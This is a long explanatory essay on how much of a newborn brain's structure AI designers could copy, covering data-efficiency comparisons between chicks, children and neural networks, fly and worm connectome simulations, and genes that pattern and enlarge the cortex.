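The chick saw only one object, but it saw that object from a great many positions. The networks trained on views, so the number of objects is a poor basis for the common claim that newborn animals need far less data than artificial networks.

Pandey and colleagues assume that a brain learns from about ten images a second, in line with a well-known rhythm in the cortex. At that rate, a chick that sleeps half the time would take in about 430,000 images on its first day and 3 million in its first week. It would take in as many images as the 80,000 from the virtual chamber in about four hours, including sleep. The best network stopped improving after about 20,000 images.

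These figures favour the network partly because they count each image only once. The network went through its 80,000 images 100 times, for a total of 8 million presentations. A chick may also replay memories while asleep, and nobody knows how many times. The experiment also doesn't show how little experience a chick needs, because Wood began testing only after a week.

So there is no good evidence that chicks need less data than networks to recognise one object from new angles. That doesn't show that networks learn as efficiently as chicks in general. The researchers also trained networks on video from cameras worn by adults in ordinary surroundings, and these did about as well on the chick test as networks trained in the empty chamber. The test may therefore be too easy to reveal many differences between learners.

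### Letting the network move

The researchers programmed the simulated agent to keep its gaze on the object as it walked. A real chick has to do this on its own, so the researchers had in effect supplied part of the chick's behaviour.

Pak and colleagues had earlier let networks control their own virtual bodies in the same kind of chamber. The networks received no outside reward, only an internal one for encountering something new or hard to predict. The researchers tried three versions of this artificial curiosity across 312 agents.

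Every chick imprinted, but only 37 percent of the agents did, and only 5 percent recognised the object across new views. More agents preferred the unfamiliar object, which looked more like what they had seen before. The chicks also behaved much like one another, while agents with the same learning rule and surroundings developed very differently from one another.

Similar networks had learned to recognise the objects when researchers fed them images, so vision was probably not the main problem. The reward is a more likely cause, because curiosity draws an agent towards new things, while an imprinted chick prefers the thing it already knows. The agents' networks were also small, and a better design might close much of the gap.

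In a March 2026 talk, Samantha Wood argued that perceptual and cognitive abilities can emerge when general-purpose networks are coupled with specialised bodies. On that view, a designer could use a simple network but would still have to copy features of the animal's body, which also come from the genome.

The first simulations also left out the retinal waves that occur before a chick hatches. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, simulated these waves and trained transformers on up to 160,000 images of them. The transformers developed three features of newborn visual systems: the early layers became sensitive to edges, the later layers became sensitive to shapes, and each successive layer responded to larger parts of the image.

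The paper presents this as a test of whether such organisation can develop without genes to instruct it. But the simulator used wave settings for real chicks, and a chick's genes build the retina that produces the waves. The results suggest that evolution can specify a wave generator and a learning rule instead of a detailed wiring plan. They also give designers who know what the waves are like a way to copy part of inborn structure without tracing any connections.

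### Sixty-one hours with one child

Researchers can't raise a child in a white box, but they can record what a child sees with a head-mounted camera. Sullivan, Mei and colleagues (2021) released *SAYCam*, a dataset of about 500 hours of video from three children who wore such a camera for about two hours a week from the age of 6 months to 32 months.

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of recordings from one boy to study how children learn their first words. A child who hears "ball" could connect the word with the object, its colour or the way it bounces. Some psychologists think children need inborn assumptions about word meanings to rule out the other possibilities. Others think children learn mostly by noticing which words and sights occur together.

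The researchers paired 600,000 video frames with 37,500 utterances. One part of their network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another part did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists more similar when the frame and utterance occurred together, and less similar when they didn't. The network had no built-in assumptions about what words mean.

In the test, the network received a word and had to choose the matching picture from four. Guessing would score 25 percent.

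| Network | Frames from the boy's own recordings (22 categories) | Photographs of objects on a white background (64 categories) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the boy's recordings | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Same, but with utterances paired with the wrong frames | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images from the web | 66.7% | 99.4% |

The near-chance score in the second row shows that the network learned from words and sights occurring together. In the boy's surroundings, it did almost as well as CLIP, which was trained on vastly more data, but it did very poorly on unfamiliar photographs. It seems to have learned to recognise the balls and cars in this boy's life, but not most others.

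By 18 to 24 months, children understand about 300 words on average. The network's lower performance doesn't prove that a lack of inborn structure was the cause, because the recordings covered only about 1 percent of the boy's waking hours. It might have done better with the rest.

The researchers also gave the network a head start by using written transcripts, in which the words were already separate, while a baby has to find words in a continuous stream of sound. The network's task was also much easier than learning a language. It averaged the words in each utterance and ignored their order, so it couldn't distinguish "the dog chased the cat" from "the cat chased the dog". It couldn't speak or ask questions. It had difficulty even matching nouns to pictures when the objects varied a lot in appearance, as hands and toys do.

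### More children and more hours

Results from one boy might not apply to other children. In *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, Vong and Lake (2026) therefore used speech-recognition software to transcribe the recordings of all three children. This gave them about 266,000 utterances, seven times as many as before. They trained separate networks on each child's recordings, and all of them learned to match words with objects. This learning also carried over to frames from the other children's videos. Changing the network's design made only a modest difference.

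All three families spoke English, and the main caregiver in each was a psychologist, so the sample is hardly typical. The speech-recognition software had learned from far more speech than any child hears, so the networks relied indirectly on a huge amount of outside data even though they trained on one child's experience.

A newer collection called BabyView has more children, better cameras and, according to *BabyVLM-V2* (2025), data from motion sensors. When the psychologist Bria Long and colleagues trained networks on BabyView, the networks improved with more hours of video but still did worse than networks trained on curated data, especially at vision. This could mean that children have better learning rules or more inborn structure, but the networks also lacked most of what the children experienced.

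*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) describes tests of another early ability, the intuitive understanding of physics. Psychologists test babies by showing them impossible events, such as an object vanishing, and measuring whether they look longer than they do at possible ones. Researchers can test a network similarly by having it predict the next moments of a video and measuring its error. If the network understands the physics, the error should be larger for impossible events. The paper argues that video from a child's point of view may not be enough to teach a network intuitive physics.

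### A hundred million words

Written language is much easier to collect than video. Language models are networks that learn to predict words from the surrounding text. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers compete to train the best language model on a limited amount of text (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, 2025). The limit is 10 million words in the smaller competition and 100 million in the larger one (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, 2026).

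The organisers chose these limits to resemble a child's experience. Recordings in homes suggest that children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. Large language models train on trillions of words.

| Learner | Words |
|---|---|
| Child by age 5, Frank's lower bound | 6 million |
| Child by age 12 | 24 to 84 million |
| BabyLM model | 10 or 100 million |
| Meta's Llama 3 (2024) | About 11 trillion |

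A child who heard 7 million words a year would need about 1.6 million years to hear as many words as Llama 3 trained on. But Llama 3 also learned a great deal of law, chemistry and computer code, which no child learns from hearing people talk. So the figures don't show how many more words a network needs than a child to learn the same things.

BabyLM gives a better comparison. One of its main tests presents pairs of sentences such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. ELC-BERT, from researchers at the University of Oslo, won in 2023. Two of the same researchers won in 2024 with GPT-BERT, which is trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words.

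GPT-BERT chose the grammatical sentence about 86 percent of the time after training on 100 million words, and about 81 percent after training on 10 million. Individual people agree with the linguists' answers about 89 percent of the time, and a majority vote of several people agrees about 96 percent. Some individual errors are probably due to inattention, so the majority vote may be the better measure of what people know. By either measure, the model learned much of English grammar from roughly the amount of language a child hears.

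GPT-BERT learned much less about the world. Another test describes a situation and asks which of two statements fits it, for example whether a person will find a heavy piano easy or hard to lift. People get about 95 percent right, but GPT-BERT got about 58 percent, not far above chance. Children learn such facts partly by lifting and dropping things, which the model cannot do with text.

The amount of text also understates how much practice the models get. ELC-BERT went through its text hundreds of times, whereas a child hears most sentences once. For 2025, the organisers limited models to ten passes through the text.

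In principle, pictures could supply some of the missing knowledge. BabyLM has included a competition for models that learn from images and text, but in 2024 no entry did better than the organisers' own basic models. Engineers could easily supply the images, but they didn't yet have a model that could learn well from them.

### What a recording leaves out

Bostrom was right that cameras and microphones make sights and sounds easy to record. But a child also feels things, acts on them and gets replies from other people, and a recording lacks all of this.

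In 1963, long before neural networks could learn from video, Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment that showed the importance of action. They used ten pairs of kittens that they otherwise kept in the dark. One kitten in each pair walked around a striped drum while its movements carried the other in a small gondola. Both saw much the same things, but only the kittens that walked developed normal visually guided behaviour. The passengers didn't stretch out their paws when approaching a surface or avoid an apparent drop, though they recovered after a couple of days of moving freely in the light. A network trained on video from a camera on a child's head is in the same position as the passengers. The video shows the results of the child's movements but not what the child was trying to do, and the network cannot make different movements.

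Responses from other people are also important. In 2003 Patricia Kuhl and colleagues had Mandarin speakers play with and read to nine-month-old American babies in 12 sessions. Afterwards, the babies could distinguish Mandarin sounds that English doesn't use. Other babies watched or listened to recordings of the same speakers and learned nothing measurable. They heard much the same sounds, and some saw the same sights, but nobody responded to them.

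In 2014 Sarah Roseberry and colleagues found that toddlers aged 24 to 30 months learned new verbs over a live video call but not from a recorded video. A camera, a screen and a loudspeaker can therefore carry the necessary input if someone at the other end responds. Bostrom's proposal already included adults, but they are much harder to supply than cameras. Even if only a tenth of a four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours involved close attention from an adult, giving each machine the same attention would take nearly a year of full-time work. Engineers could copy a trained machine, but they would have to repeat the work for each new initial structure they wanted to test.

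Robots can supply some of the missing actions. *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (2026) compares a network that learned to count from images and a robot's movements with one that learned from images alone. With a tenth of the training data, the network with movements was right about 90 percent of the time and the one without them about 75 percent. The advantage persisted when both had more data. However, if the robot's movements already follow the number of objects, they may give away part of the answer, whereas a child has to discover which movements are useful for counting.

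Touch is still difficult to reproduce. Engineers have built robot fingertips that measure pressure and texture, but neither SAYCam nor BabyView records what a baby feels with its hands, mouth and skin. Even a perfect recording of touch would have the same limitation as video, because what a hand feels depends on how it moves.

A simulation can run faster than real time and give a learner control of its body, as it did for the virtual chicks. Parents are much harder to simulate. One BabyLM competition lets a small model learn by interacting with a larger one, which can respond at any hour and at little cost. But the larger model may have learned from trillions of words, so the small model would benefit indirectly from far more language than a child ever hears.

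## The fruit fly's wiring diagram

A designer could try to copy an animal's inborn brain structure from a complete map of its connections, instead of recreating the animal's experience. The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* is the best test so far of how much such a map helps. With about 140,000 neurons in its brain, it can walk, fly, court a mate and form long-term memories. Researchers have had a map of the whole brain since 2024.

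### How to make a connectome

The gap between two neurons at a synapse is 10 to 20 nanometres wide, far too narrow for an ordinary light microscope to resolve. Researchers therefore use electron microscopes, which need extremely thin slices or a freshly exposed surface. For *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) cut the brain and nerve cord (the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord) of one female fly into 7,010 slices, each 45 nanometres thick. A human hair is almost 2,000 times thicker.

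Software then lines up the images and follows each neuron from slice to slice, like following one wire through photographs of a cut cable. Neural networks mark the synapses and estimate which neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries its signal, each neuron releases. This usually indicates whether the neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours. The first people to map the worm *C. elegans* had to trace its neurons by hand. In International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, the biologist Gerald Rubin recalls that they had bought a giant computer for the job by 1971. After about two years they realised it was far too weak, so they used coloured markers on photographic prints instead.

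The software sometimes merges two neurons or cuts off a branch, and people have to find and correct these mistakes. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) estimates that this proofreading took 33 person-years for FlyWire, a map of a female fly's brain. Fly laboratories, teams at Princeton and Cambridge, and volunteers from the public shared the work. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) maps a male's brain and nerve cord. The imaging alone took seven microscopes 13 months. These microscopes shave the tissue with a beam of ions and photograph each newly exposed surface.

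| Map | Neurons | Proofreading | Synapses with both neurons identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlyWire, female brain | 139,255 | 33 person-years | About 42% |
| Female brain and nerve cord | About 156,000 | 38.6 person-years | 18% |
| Male brain and nerve cord | 166,691 | 44 person-years | 40% |

The percentages in the last column are low because the receiving side of a synapse usually sits on a thin twig, and many twigs have not yet been joined to their neurons in the reconstruction. In FlyWire, 94 percent of the sending sides belong to a proofread neuron, but only 45 percent of the receiving sides do.

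These gaps do limited damage because two connected neurons usually share several synapses. Dorkenwald and colleagues count a connection only if they find at least five, which removes most false connections. If they found a random 42 percent of all synapses, they would still count a connection of 20 synapses more than 95 percent of the time. But they would never count a connection of only three or four, and the missed synapses aren't really random, since one lost twig can carry many of them.

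To check the tracing, the researchers proofread 826 neurons again, and the two versions agreed 99.2 percent by volume. FlyWire also largely matches an earlier partial map of another fly's brain in the number of neurons of each type and in the strong connections. But it leaves out electrical synapses, where current passes directly between neurons, because the images are not sharp enough to show them.

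### Is this wiring inborn?

The FlyWire fly was a seven-day-old adult, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, so it had a week of adult experience. The agreement between flies suggests that experience changes their strong connections little. It doesn't prove this, because laboratory flies live in similar bottles and have similar experiences, just as all normally reared monkeys see faces.

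Experiments that remove the input are more convincing. In 2006, Robin Hiesinger and colleagues examined flies with mutations that stopped the light-sensing cells from producing or passing on normal signals. The cells still connected to the right partners, so at least this part of the visual system can form its basic wiring without sight or spontaneous activity.

The mushroom body, which flies need for learning about smells, varies much more from one fly to another, and some of its connections are close to random. Random connections can still be inborn if the genome specifies roughly how many connections each neuron makes, while which neurons it connects to is random. Learning then adjusts the connections that lead out of the mushroom body.

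### How genes wire a fly's sense of smell

FlyWire contains about 2.7 million connections of at least five synapses. Naming one neuron out of 139,255 takes about 17 bits, so a list of these connections needs

2.7 × 10⁶ connections × 17 bits = 46 million bits.

The fly's genome has roughly 140 million letters, or 280 million bits. Unlike the human genome, it would have room for a full list of its brain's connections. Flies nevertheless seem to build their brains by rules. Their neurons belong to some 8,400 types, and some types recur hundreds of times, once for every facet of the eye, though the genes have to specify each type only once.

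The fly's sense of smell shows how such rules work. About 50 types of smell neuron detect different odours, and 50 types of projection neuron carry the signals deeper into the brain. Each type of smell neuron connects to one type of projection neuron.

The neurons all carry the same genome, so development first has to make them different. Proteins called transcription factors switch genes on and off. The precursor cells that produce neurons contain different transcription factors depending on where they are and how many times they have divided. Their daughter cells therefore switch on different genes, which give each type of neuron its own odour receptor or its own set of surface proteins.

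Chemical gradients, which are differences in concentration, then guide growing fibres to roughly the right place. A fibre can grow towards or away from the higher concentration. Liqun Luo's group at Stanford found that the projection neurons spread their receiving branches before the smell neurons' fibres arrive. A repellent protein is most concentrated at one corner of the area, and neurons with more of the matching receptor settle further from that corner.

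The smell neurons' fibres grow in along fixed routes, so each needs to be matched only with a partner among the cells it passes. *Rewiring an olfactory circuit by altering cell-surface combinatorial code* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a fibre puts out many branches along the way and keeps only those that touch a suitable partner. Proteins on the surfaces of the two cells determine whether they are suitable partners. Some of these proteins make cells stick together when both carry them, while others make cells repel each other. *Repulsions instruct synaptic partner matching in an olfactory circuit* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) identifies three pairs of repelling proteins that keep wrong partners apart.

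Combinations of surface proteins can distinguish types of neuron, so no protein has to be unique to one type. Ten proteins, each either abundant or scarce, allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, far more than are needed to distinguish 50 types. Duan, Okuwa and colleagues (2026), in *Beat- and Side-family cell-surface molecules are expressed combinatorially in the partner neurons*, found that two further families of surface proteins also occur in a specific combination in each type.

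Lyu and colleagues tested this code by changing it. They chose a type of smell neuron that detects a male pheromone and discourages males from courting each other, and tried to connect it to a projection neuron that encourages courtship. Changing one protein at a time moved few fibres to the new partner, but changing five at once moved nearly all of them. Leaving out any of the five made the switch less complete. The new partner then responded to the male pheromone, and rewired males placed with a normal male made the wing movements of courtship significantly more often.

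Testing the proteins one at a time would have suggested that each mattered little, so the experiment is a clear example of inborn parts that are hard to test alone. It also shows that a small genetic change can redirect a behaviour. But five proteins were enough only because the fly already had the rest of the courtship circuit, along with the muscles and wings it controls.

In many animals, neural activity later removes some of the connections. Each muscle fibre in a newborn mouse receives input from several motor neurons, which compete until only one remains, and more active neurons have an advantage. Retinal waves refine the visual map in a similar way. The fly's smell circuit depends much less on activity, because surface proteins bring the right neurons together.

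Two of the fly's transcription factors, *fruitless* and *doublesex*, also help make male and female brains different. Berg and colleagues found 262 types of neuron only in the male, 69 only in the female, and 114 in both sexes but with different shapes. About a tenth of the male-only neurons use neither gene, according to The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*, and may differ because of their neighbours. A designer with a full list of the genes active in each cell would still need to know how the cells influence each other.

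### Simulating a fly from its connections

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tested how much the wiring predicts on its own. They used FlyWire to simulate about 127,400 neurons, all with the same electrical properties. Each has a voltage v, which rests at −52 millivolts, and an input g from other neurons. The voltage changes at the rate

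dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) ÷ 20 milliseconds.

A steady input of g makes the neuron's voltage settle g millivolts above rest. The neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts, which happens with a steady input of 8 but not with 6. When it fires, it raises or lowers the input of each neuron it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. This effect fades within milliseconds. The researchers took almost all the settings from earlier studies of flies and adjusted only the strength per synapse.

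The researchers first activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar. A motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, fired in every simulation. When they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100.

They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The simulation had predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types predicted to have no effect, 4 also made the fly extend it. That makes 95 percent of the predictions correct, but predicting no effect for every type would have been correct 87 percent of the time. Of the 164 predictions the researchers could test across all experiments, 91 percent were correct. Excluding this experiment, the figure was 84 percent, which is a better guide to how well the method works.

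Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Researchers had thought that one group of taste neurons attracted flies to salt. In the simulation these neurons suppressed feeding, though not when the sugar signal was strong, and tests on flies confirmed both results. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of sensory neurons connect directly to the same neuron, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The simulation correctly predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly. Three inhibitory neurons seem to block the second group, an effect that is hard to guess from a list of direct connections.

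Every simulated neuron is silent until it receives input, whereas many real ones fire all the time. The simulation therefore missed the effect of an inhibitory neuron that probably promotes feeding by silencing another inhibitory neuron. It also failed for a neuron that probably releases neuropeptides, small proteins that can affect cells beyond the synapse. Shiu and colleagues also left out hunger, electrical synapses and the different shapes of neurons, and they tested only simple reflexes.

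### Training the missing properties

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used training to estimate some of the properties that a map lacks. They simulated 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the fly's motion-detecting pathways, with about 1.5 million connections. They fixed which neurons connect, how many synapses they share and whether the effect is excitatory or inhibitory. That left 734 unknown numbers, including how quickly each type responds and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of types.

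The researchers adjusted these numbers until the network could estimate motion in clips from an animated film, without using any recordings from a fly's brain. They repeated the training 50 times and compared the ten best networks with results from 26 earlier studies. For all 32 neuron types where the answer was known, the networks' typical response correctly showed whether the neuron responds more strongly to increases or decreases in light. The networks also identified the neurons known to detect the direction of motion.

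Good predictions required both the wiring and the training. Networks with the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers could still predict preferences for light or dark, but they predicted direction poorly. Trained networks also did not predict well when the researchers specified only which types of neurons connect, and not which individual neurons do.

The wiring and the task together did not fully determine how the simulated neurons behaved. One type of neuron responds to upward motion in real flies, but in the trained networks it sometimes preferred upward motion, sometimes downward, and sometimes neither. The networks with the correct preference did best, but their average error was less than half a percent lower than that of the networks with the opposite preference. The researchers also assumed that neurons of one type are identical and that the same circuit repeats perfectly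 across the eye. Most importantly, they had to know the circuit's function, which is much harder to specify for a circuit involved in planning than for one that detects motion.

Neither simulation shows that a map amounts to a working fly. After the journal *Cell* published the male map on 3 September 2026, hobbyists connected a simulation of it to the video game Doom. According to ilsoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*, they chose which neurons would control turning, moving and shooting. Some of the behaviour therefore came from their choices rather than the fly's wiring.

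### What the worm's map leaves out

The worm *C. elegans* is a useful check because researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986. The worm has only 302 neurons, yet nobody has fully reproduced its behaviour from the diagram. In 2024, researchers in Beijing published a simulated worm that zigzags towards a target. They modelled 136 of the neurons and adjusted the connection strengths to match recordings of real worms. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* mentions a whole-brain model of the worm that researchers also fitted to recorded activity.

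An electron microscope shows that a synapse exists, but not how strongly it acts. The same neurotransmitter can also excite some cells and inhibit others, depending on their receptors. Most worm neurons respond with gradual changes in voltage instead of all-or-nothing firing, so simulating them requires knowing how each one responds to input. Researchers have measured these responses directly in only some of the neurons.

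The worm's neurons also send many signals outside synapses. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues activated worm neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded, covering more than 20,000 pairs. The wiring predicted the responses poorly, partly because neuropeptides carry signals between neurons that have no direct connection. Such chemicals can also change what a circuit does without changing its connections. The few dozen neurons that control a crab's stomach, for example, can produce different rhythms depending on which chemicals reach them.

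Finally, the worm can learn, for example to avoid the smell of bacteria that made it ill, and a single map doesn't show the learning rule.

The fly simulations probably did better because the researchers chose fast pathways with known inputs and outputs. Nobody has reproduced a fly's whole behaviour either. The worm therefore supports the idea that inborn structure is hard to copy because it is hard to record. Besides the wiring, researchers need to measure how each neuron responds, how strong each connection is, which chemicals spread between cells and how activity changes the connections. Some of these measurements require a living animal, and nobody can yet make all of them in the same animal.

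### Mice, people and learned connections

Complete maps of mammal brains are still far away. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing about 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. The researchers had also recorded the activity of many of the same neurons while the mouse watched videos. A year earlier, researchers at Harvard and Google had mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex that surgeons had removed from a patient with epilepsy. A whole mouse brain is several hundred times larger than either sample, and a human brain is more than a million times larger.

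Some newer maps cover larger areas in less detail. *Most Detailed Atlas of the Mouse Motor Cortex Completed* (Liu, 2026) describes a map that divides the area controlling movement into 16 parts according to where they send signals, but the map doesn't show individual synapses. According to *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*, researchers are now mapping the whole brain of a young zebrafish, which is small enough for current methods.

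The FlyWire team proofread about 4,200 neurons per person-year. At that rate, a mouse's roughly 70 million neurons would take 17,000 person-years, and a human's 86 billion would take 20 million. Better software should greatly reduce these times, but mammal neurons are often much longer than a fly's, so they take more work to trace.

Even a perfect map of an adult mammal's brain would not show which connections are inborn, because a synapse that formed before birth can look the same as one that formed during learning. When mice learn a new movement, their motor cortex begins to grow new connections within hours. Young children form many more synapses than they keep, and experience influences which ones survive. Copying an adult's knowledge would require all of these connections, but Bostrom wanted the structure a child starts with.

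A map of a newborn brain would contain fewer learned connections, but it would also leave out inborn structure that develops later, such as the protein mesh that helps to end critical periods. Researchers could instead map the brains of genetically identical mice raised in different, controlled surroundings. Connections that appeared in every mouse would be good candidates for inborn wiring, unless an experience all the mice shared had produced them.

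Differences between the mice would be harder to interpret, because chance also affects wiring. In 2021, researchers published wiring maps of eight genetically identical worms of different ages and found that many weak connections varied from worm to worm. To separate learning from chance, researchers would need several maps for each kind of upbringing. They do not yet have enough maps even to measure how much fly brains normally differ.

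## Genes that lay out the cortex, and gene copies found only in humans

A wiring map shows the result of development but not the instructions that produced it. Geneticists study those instructions by changing a gene in an embryo and seeing how the brain develops. They have learned a good deal this way about how genes divide the mammalian cortex into areas, and something about how the human cortex became so large.

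### How the cortex gets its areas

The early cortex is a thin sheet of dividing cells with no visible borders. Small groups of cells at its edges, called *signalling centres*, release proteins into the surrounding tissue. A centre at the front releases FGF8, and another along the inner edge releases proteins of the Wnt and BMP families. Each protein is most concentrated near its source, and cells respond to the local concentration by making more or less of certain transcription factors. One of these factors, Emx2, is abundant at the back of the sheet, where the visual cortex will form, and scarce at the front. Another, Pax6, has roughly the opposite gradient. The mixture of factors in a cell helps determine which area it will belong to.

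Suppose, as a simplification, that the concentration of FGF8 halves with every tenth of the cortex's length from front to back, and that each border that depends on FGF8 forms where the concentration falls to a certain level. If the source releases twice as much FGF8, all of these borders move back by a tenth of the cortex's length.

In 2001 Tomomi Fukuchi-Shimogori and Elizabeth Grove tested this in mouse embryos. Adding FGF8 at the front shifted the whisker area back, and soaking up some of the natural FGF8 shifted it forward. When they created a second source at the back, some mice developed a partial second whisker area.

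Changing the transcription factors also resizes areas. *Genetic mechanisms control the linear scaling between related cortical primary and higher order sensory areas* describes mice that make too much Emx2. Their primary visual area is about 150 percent of its normal size, but the whole cortex is no larger. The neighbouring higher visual areas seem to grow with it. In *Emx1 Is Required for Neocortical Area Patterning*, Stocker and O'Leary (2016) deleted a related gene and found a smaller visual area and larger frontal and motor areas. Earlier studies missed this effect because they examined the mice around birth, before the areas were mature.

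A cortical area can work worse when it is larger than normal. In 2007 O'Leary's group tested mice with too much Emx2, whose areas for touch and movement were smaller than normal, and mice with too little, whose areas were larger. Both kinds did worse than normal mice on tests of touch and movement, perhaps because the resized areas no longer matched the parts of the brain they connect to.

The gradients do not depend on sensory experience. In mutant mice whose fibres from the thalamus never reach the cortex, the main patterns of gene activity still look normal at birth. The fibres later sharpen the differences between primary areas and their neighbours. So the genome supplies a rough layout using a few overlapping gradients instead of specifying each cell's position.

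Researchers can't alter these genes in people, but they can compare people's DNA with their brain scans. In 2020 Katrina Grasby and colleagues did this for 51,665 people and found 199 places in the genome associated with the structure of the cortex, 187 with its surface area and 12 with its thickness. Variants associated with total area tended to lie in stretches of DNA that regulate genes before birth. Those associated with the area of particular regions clustered near genes for Wnt signalling, as the mouse experiments would suggest. But each variant has a tiny effect, and like the variants linked to test scores, these variants explain differences between people who all have a human cortex. Researchers have to compare species to find out what made the cortex human.

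### Three gene copies that other apes lack

Cells sometimes duplicate a stretch of DNA by mistake. The spare copy of a gene can then change while the original keeps its function. Three such copies, which no other living ape has in working form, affect either the stem cells that produce the cortex or the synapses between its neurons.

Those stem cells are called *radial glia*. When one divides, it usually produces another radial glial cell and a *basal progenitor*, which can divide again before its descendants become neurons. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* explains that neurons for the deep layers of the cortex form first and those for the upper layers later. Extra basal progenitors therefore add mostly upper-layer neurons, many of which connect different parts of the cortex.

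| Gene | Arose (years ago) | Main effect | Studied in | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARHGAP11B | About 5 million | More basal progenitors | Mice, ferrets, marmoset fetuses, organoids | More flexible memory in mice |
| NOTCH2NL | 3 to 4 million | Stem cells keep dividing for longer | Mouse embryos, organoids | Not tested in these experiments |
| SRGAP2C | 2 to 3 million | More synapses, which mature more slowly | Mice, human neurons in mouse brains | Better learning of a touch task in mice |

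ARHGAP11B is a partial copy of a gene that all apes have. According to *Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis*, a later change to one DNA letter gave its protein a new ending. The protein works in the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy, and changes how progenitors use the nutrient glutamine.

*Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* reviews experiments in which researchers put the gene ARHGAP11B into other animals. Mouse embryos with the gene produced more basal progenitors, and in half of the cases the normally smooth cortex folded. *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex* (Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues, 2018) reports that ferrets with the gene also produced neurons for longer and had more of them in the upper layers. The marmoset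 experiment was more realistic because researchers included the human DNA that switches the gene on, so it was active at roughly the natural time and strength. The monkeys' cortex grew larger and began to fold at an age when it is normally smooth. But the researchers examined only fetuses, so nobody knows how such a monkey would behave.

Researchers have tested ARHGAP11B in *organoids*, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* reports that adding the gene to chimpanzee organoids doubled the number of basal progenitors, while blocking its protein in human organoids reduced them to the chimpanzee level. This is good evidence that the gene accounts for much of the difference in the number of these cells between the two species. However, organoids have no senses or behaviour. In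 2021 Lei Xing and colleagues bred mice with ARHGAP11B that lived to adulthood. These mice had a larger cortex and did better than ordinary mice on tests of flexible memory.

NOTCH2NL is a small family of partial copies of NOTCH2, a gene that helps keep stem cells from turning into neurons too early. Chimpanzees and gorillas have only broken versions. In 2018 researchers deleted the NOTCH2NL genes from human organoids, and the stem cells turned into neurons sooner. People who lack the stretch of chromosome that contains three of these genes often have small heads, and people with an extra copy often have large ones. That stretch contains other genes too, so NOTCH2NL may not be the only cause.

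One of those neighbours is NBPF14. Eşiyok, Liutikaite and colleagues (2025), in *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance*, added it to mouse embryos and chimpanzee organoids, alone and together with NOTCH2NLB. NBPF14 alone tilted the plane in which stem cells divide, so that more of their daughter cells became basal progenitors. NOTCH2NLB alone increased the number of stem cells. Together, the two genes increased the number of basal progenitors while maintaining the supply of stem cells.

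SRGAP2C acts later, on synapses. Its protein binds to and blocks the protein made by the original gene. In 2021 Ewoud Schmidt, Franck Polleux and colleagues bred mice with SRGAP2C in their cortical neurons. Neurons in the upper layers received more connections from elsewhere in the cortex, and the mice were better at learning to tell things apart by touch.

Three years later, Baptiste Libé-Philippot, Pierre Vanderhaeghen and colleagues suppressed SRGAP2C and a closely related gene in human neurons, then transplanted the neurons into mouse brains. The synapses matured much faster than usual and after 18 months looked like those of a child aged 5 to 10. Slow maturation may be useful because it gives experience more time to shape the connections, though nobody has shown that this is why the gene spread.

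Reports of cleverer mice call for some caution. *Unraveling Neurodevelopment* mentions that mice with the human gene SERPINA3 developed folds in the cortex and had better learning and memory. Global Times' *Chinese scientists identify key gene linked to evolution of human intelligence* reports the same for mice with human levels of activity in CCNB1IP1, a gene that almost all mammals have. But researchers have improved learning in mice by altering dozens of genes, many with no known connection to human evolution. Learning a maze faster is also very different from using language.

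### Switches that changed quickly in humans

Most genetic differences between species lie outside genes. Some affect *enhancers*, stretches of DNA that control when, where and how strongly a gene is active. To find the important ones, geneticists look for DNA that hardly changed during most of mammalian evolution and then changed unusually fast in humans. Tan, Higgins and colleagues count about 3,000 of these *human accelerated regions* in *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* (2025). The regions average about 260 letters, 96 percent lie outside protein-coding DNA, and almost half may be enhancers.

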